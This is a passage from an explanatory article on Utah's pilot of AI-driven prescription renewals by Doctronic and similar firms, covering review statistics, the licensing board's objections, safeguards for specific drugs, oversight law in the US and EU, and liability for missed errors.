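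The reviewing doctors probably worked for Doctronic. The agreement mentions the company's "in-house licensed physicians" and requires the first-phase reviewers to have a Utah licence, but not to be independent. The company therefore had an interest in its own doctors agreeing with its product. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, an independent evaluation has begun.

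According to the slides, reviewers also agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that some of the disagreement reflects ordinary differences between doctors. But the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they could all overlook a drug that was missing from it. Automation bias could also have raised the 91% if the doctors saw the AI's recommendation before deciding.

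The precision of the 91% figure also depends on the number of cases, which Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes only as limited. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval around 91% would run from about 86% to 95%.

### What 250 patients can and can't prove

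Suppose the doctors find no serious error in the first phase. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing none is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

If reviewers find no serious errors in 250 cases, the upper limit on the true rate of serious errors is 1.2%, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 cases it is 0.3%. The true rate could be much lower. These limits assume that reviewers would have noticed every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits double.

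| Cases with no serious error found | Upper limit if reviewers notice all | Upper limit if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

Fewer cases count than there were patients, because the AI can renew a drug wrongly only when it recommends a renewal. If each of the 250 patients made one request and the AI recommended renewal for 72% of them, it would have had only 180 chances to make that mistake, and the upper limit would be 1.7%.

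The 250 patients are also spread over 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug. If five of them took the anticoagulant apixaban, five safe renewals would be almost no evidence that other apixaban renewals are safe, as the first row of the table shows. A low overall rate could come mostly from antihistamines and vitamins.

Under the signed agreement, doctor review covers the first 250 patients "processed through the system", whatever drug they take. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026), a commentary by a Stanford health law professor, also gives the number as 250 patients. Becker's instead reports a stricter rule, that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The drug list has nine classes, so this would mean 2,250 reviews, and the 1.2% limit would apply to each class separately.

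Whether a serious error rate of 0.3% is acceptable depends on how often doctors make such errors. If the AI handled 100,000 renewals a year, it would make 300 serious errors. But doctors who approve renewals in a hurry make errors too, and if their serious error rate were 1%, patients would be better off with the AI. The agreement includes no comparison group, so the pilot won't show which is safer. A randomized trial could show this if independent reviewers examined renewals from both doctors and the AI without knowing who had approved each one.

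The monthly samples in the third phase would be an unreliable way to detect serious errors. Suppose the AI makes 2,000 renewals in a month and six are seriously wrong. A 10% random sample has a 53% chance of missing all six, and a 5% sample has a 74% chance. Over a year, the reviewers would probably find some of these errors, but patients in the other 90–95% of cases would get no benefit from the check. A sample that included more anticoagulants and fewer vitamins would find more dangerous errors for the same amount of work.

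The results also apply only to the version of the AI that the doctors reviewed. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an approved tool without repeating the same scrutiny. A new language model or a longer drug list would be a good reason to return to review before release.

### The licensing board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it began. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

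The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it launched and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They said the AI's questions covered the points the board had raised, and invited the board to examine the data.

The doctor's approval is a strong defence of the first phase but not of the later ones, in which it comes too late or never. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) made this objection in May, writing that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

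The state's argument for the later phases has to depend on the AI's questions, and some facts are hard to get by asking. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that pharmacists can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't. A patient may feel well and report no side effects while her blood pressure is far too high.

### Renewing without the full record

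Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected, but it may not show that a hospital stopped one last week or that her kidney function has declined. Critics therefore wanted the AI to have the patient's full medical record. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the office considered three options:

- require the full record, or a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician, before any renewal;
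- recommend these to patients, but let them decline and record the reason;
- leave the pilot unchanged.

It chose the second. One reason was access, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might have no record to retrieve. Another was that people already get medicines from professionals who can't see their full record. For instance, Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file without a doctor's approval.

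The office acknowledged a weakness in this comparison. An emergency department doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her, while the AI has only a text conversation. The office also accepted that past results matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews.

Its strongest claim is that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which the full record would matter most. The same memorandum undermines this. It gives metformin, a diabetes drug, and statins as examples where laboratory results are useful, and the agreement's list includes both. It also proposes new safeguards for several drugs on the list:

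- Flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, should come off the list.
- Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, should answer questions about bleeding before each refill. They should also have current laboratory results on file and see a doctor after about 90 days.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.
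- Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, should see a doctor at 60 days and every three months after that.

These rules are probably more useful than a general requirement to retrieve the record, because they specify which fact is needed and block the renewal without it. They also make renewal much less convenient for these patients, who would need regular appointments anyway.

The office weighed the risks against the harm from missed medicines, citing an estimate that they cause 125,000 US deaths a year. That estimate covers medicines missed for any reason, including cost and forgetfulness. Easier renewals would help only people who run out because they can't get a new prescription, and the pilot has not yet measured how many there are.

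### The position at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, there were apparently no results from Doctronic renewals released without prior review. In October, Origo reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal Doctronic's AI recommended. The agreement's original 12 months ended later that month, and it can be extended once, by up to a year. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme after the board's protest, but mentioned neither an extension nor a second phase. It also reported that the state had dropped two drugs from the list, while the slides for the licensing board mention one.

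Utah has approved other pilots with the same basic plan. In one, run by Legion, a company that renews psychiatric medicines, doctors review the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Legion's AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another renewal service, August AI, in which review after the prescription's release comes only in later phases. August AI will need the regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight, according to HealthDay.

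A pilot by Nolla Health goes further because its AI chooses a new treatment, from eight acne medicines that patients apply to the skin. A doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release, reviews those for the next 400 every week, and then samples at least 10% each month. If the first 100 cases contain no serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate is still 3%. That would be alarming for an anticoagulant, but it matters much less for a cream that usually causes nothing worse than redness or peeling, and a weekly review can catch many problems before they become serious. Nolla also met the licensing board before its launch, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, which is a clear improvement on relying on the company's own doctors.

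### What the law asks of the reviewer

US federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other things, advise a health professional and let her independently review the basis for its advice, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. In its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, the FDA asks developers to explain the software's data and logic in plain language. Because this requirement is about whether the professional can check the advice, a tool could meet it even if most of its users approved everything within seconds.

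The exemption fits the later phases in Utah poorly, because no professional reviews the advice before the software acts on it. The agreement leaves federal law in force, since Utah can waive only its own rules. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot depends on that decision, which the agency could change.

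Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and reject the system's output, and stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to approve every output in advance, since the degree of oversight depends on the risk and the setting. Reviewing a sample of prescriptions could therefore be enough for an acne cream but not for an anticoagulant. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

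In the UK, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, holds them responsible for the prescriptions they sign, so a doctor who signs one on a tool's advice is still responsible for it.

### Who is liable for a missed error?

Suppose the AI recommends renewing apixaban for a man whose kidney function has worsened, a doctor approves it, and he has a serious bleed. To win a negligence claim against her, he would generally have to show that a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the problem and that catching it would have prevented the bleed. The AI's recommendation would not in itself excuse her. But if she was not given the kidney result, she could argue that a careful reviewer would have approved the renewal too. His lawyer could reply that a careful reviewer would have asked for the result.

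Utah's agreement leaves a patient's right to sue intact. It protects doctors from professional discipline if they rely on the AI only by being the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. First-phase reviewers do more than serve as the named prescriber, so it is unclear whether this protection covers them.

The company's liability is less certain. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello says courts have not decided whether the company behind the AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Utah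 office proposed removing the first clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals in the pilot. The company has agreed to cover claims against the office and the licensing division that arise from its work in the pilot.

The pharmacist who dispenses the apixaban could also be sued. US pharmacists share responsibility for the prescriptions they fill, but *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles, lists as an open question how this applies to an AI's decision. The label that identifies a renewal as AI-generated could count against the pharmacist if a court decided it should have prompted a closer check.

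The patient's legal options depend on the phase. In the second phase, a doctor who reads the renewal after the man has started taking the tablets can't be blamed for releasing it, but she could be liable if she noticed the problem and was slow to contact him. In the third phase, there is at least a 90% chance that no doctor reads it. He would then have no reviewer to sue, and his claim would depend on the untested liability of the company or the pharmacist. According to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), US states expect licensed people to remain accountable for care that AI delivers. Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even when no person wrote them, but that doesn't settle whether the clinician was negligent.
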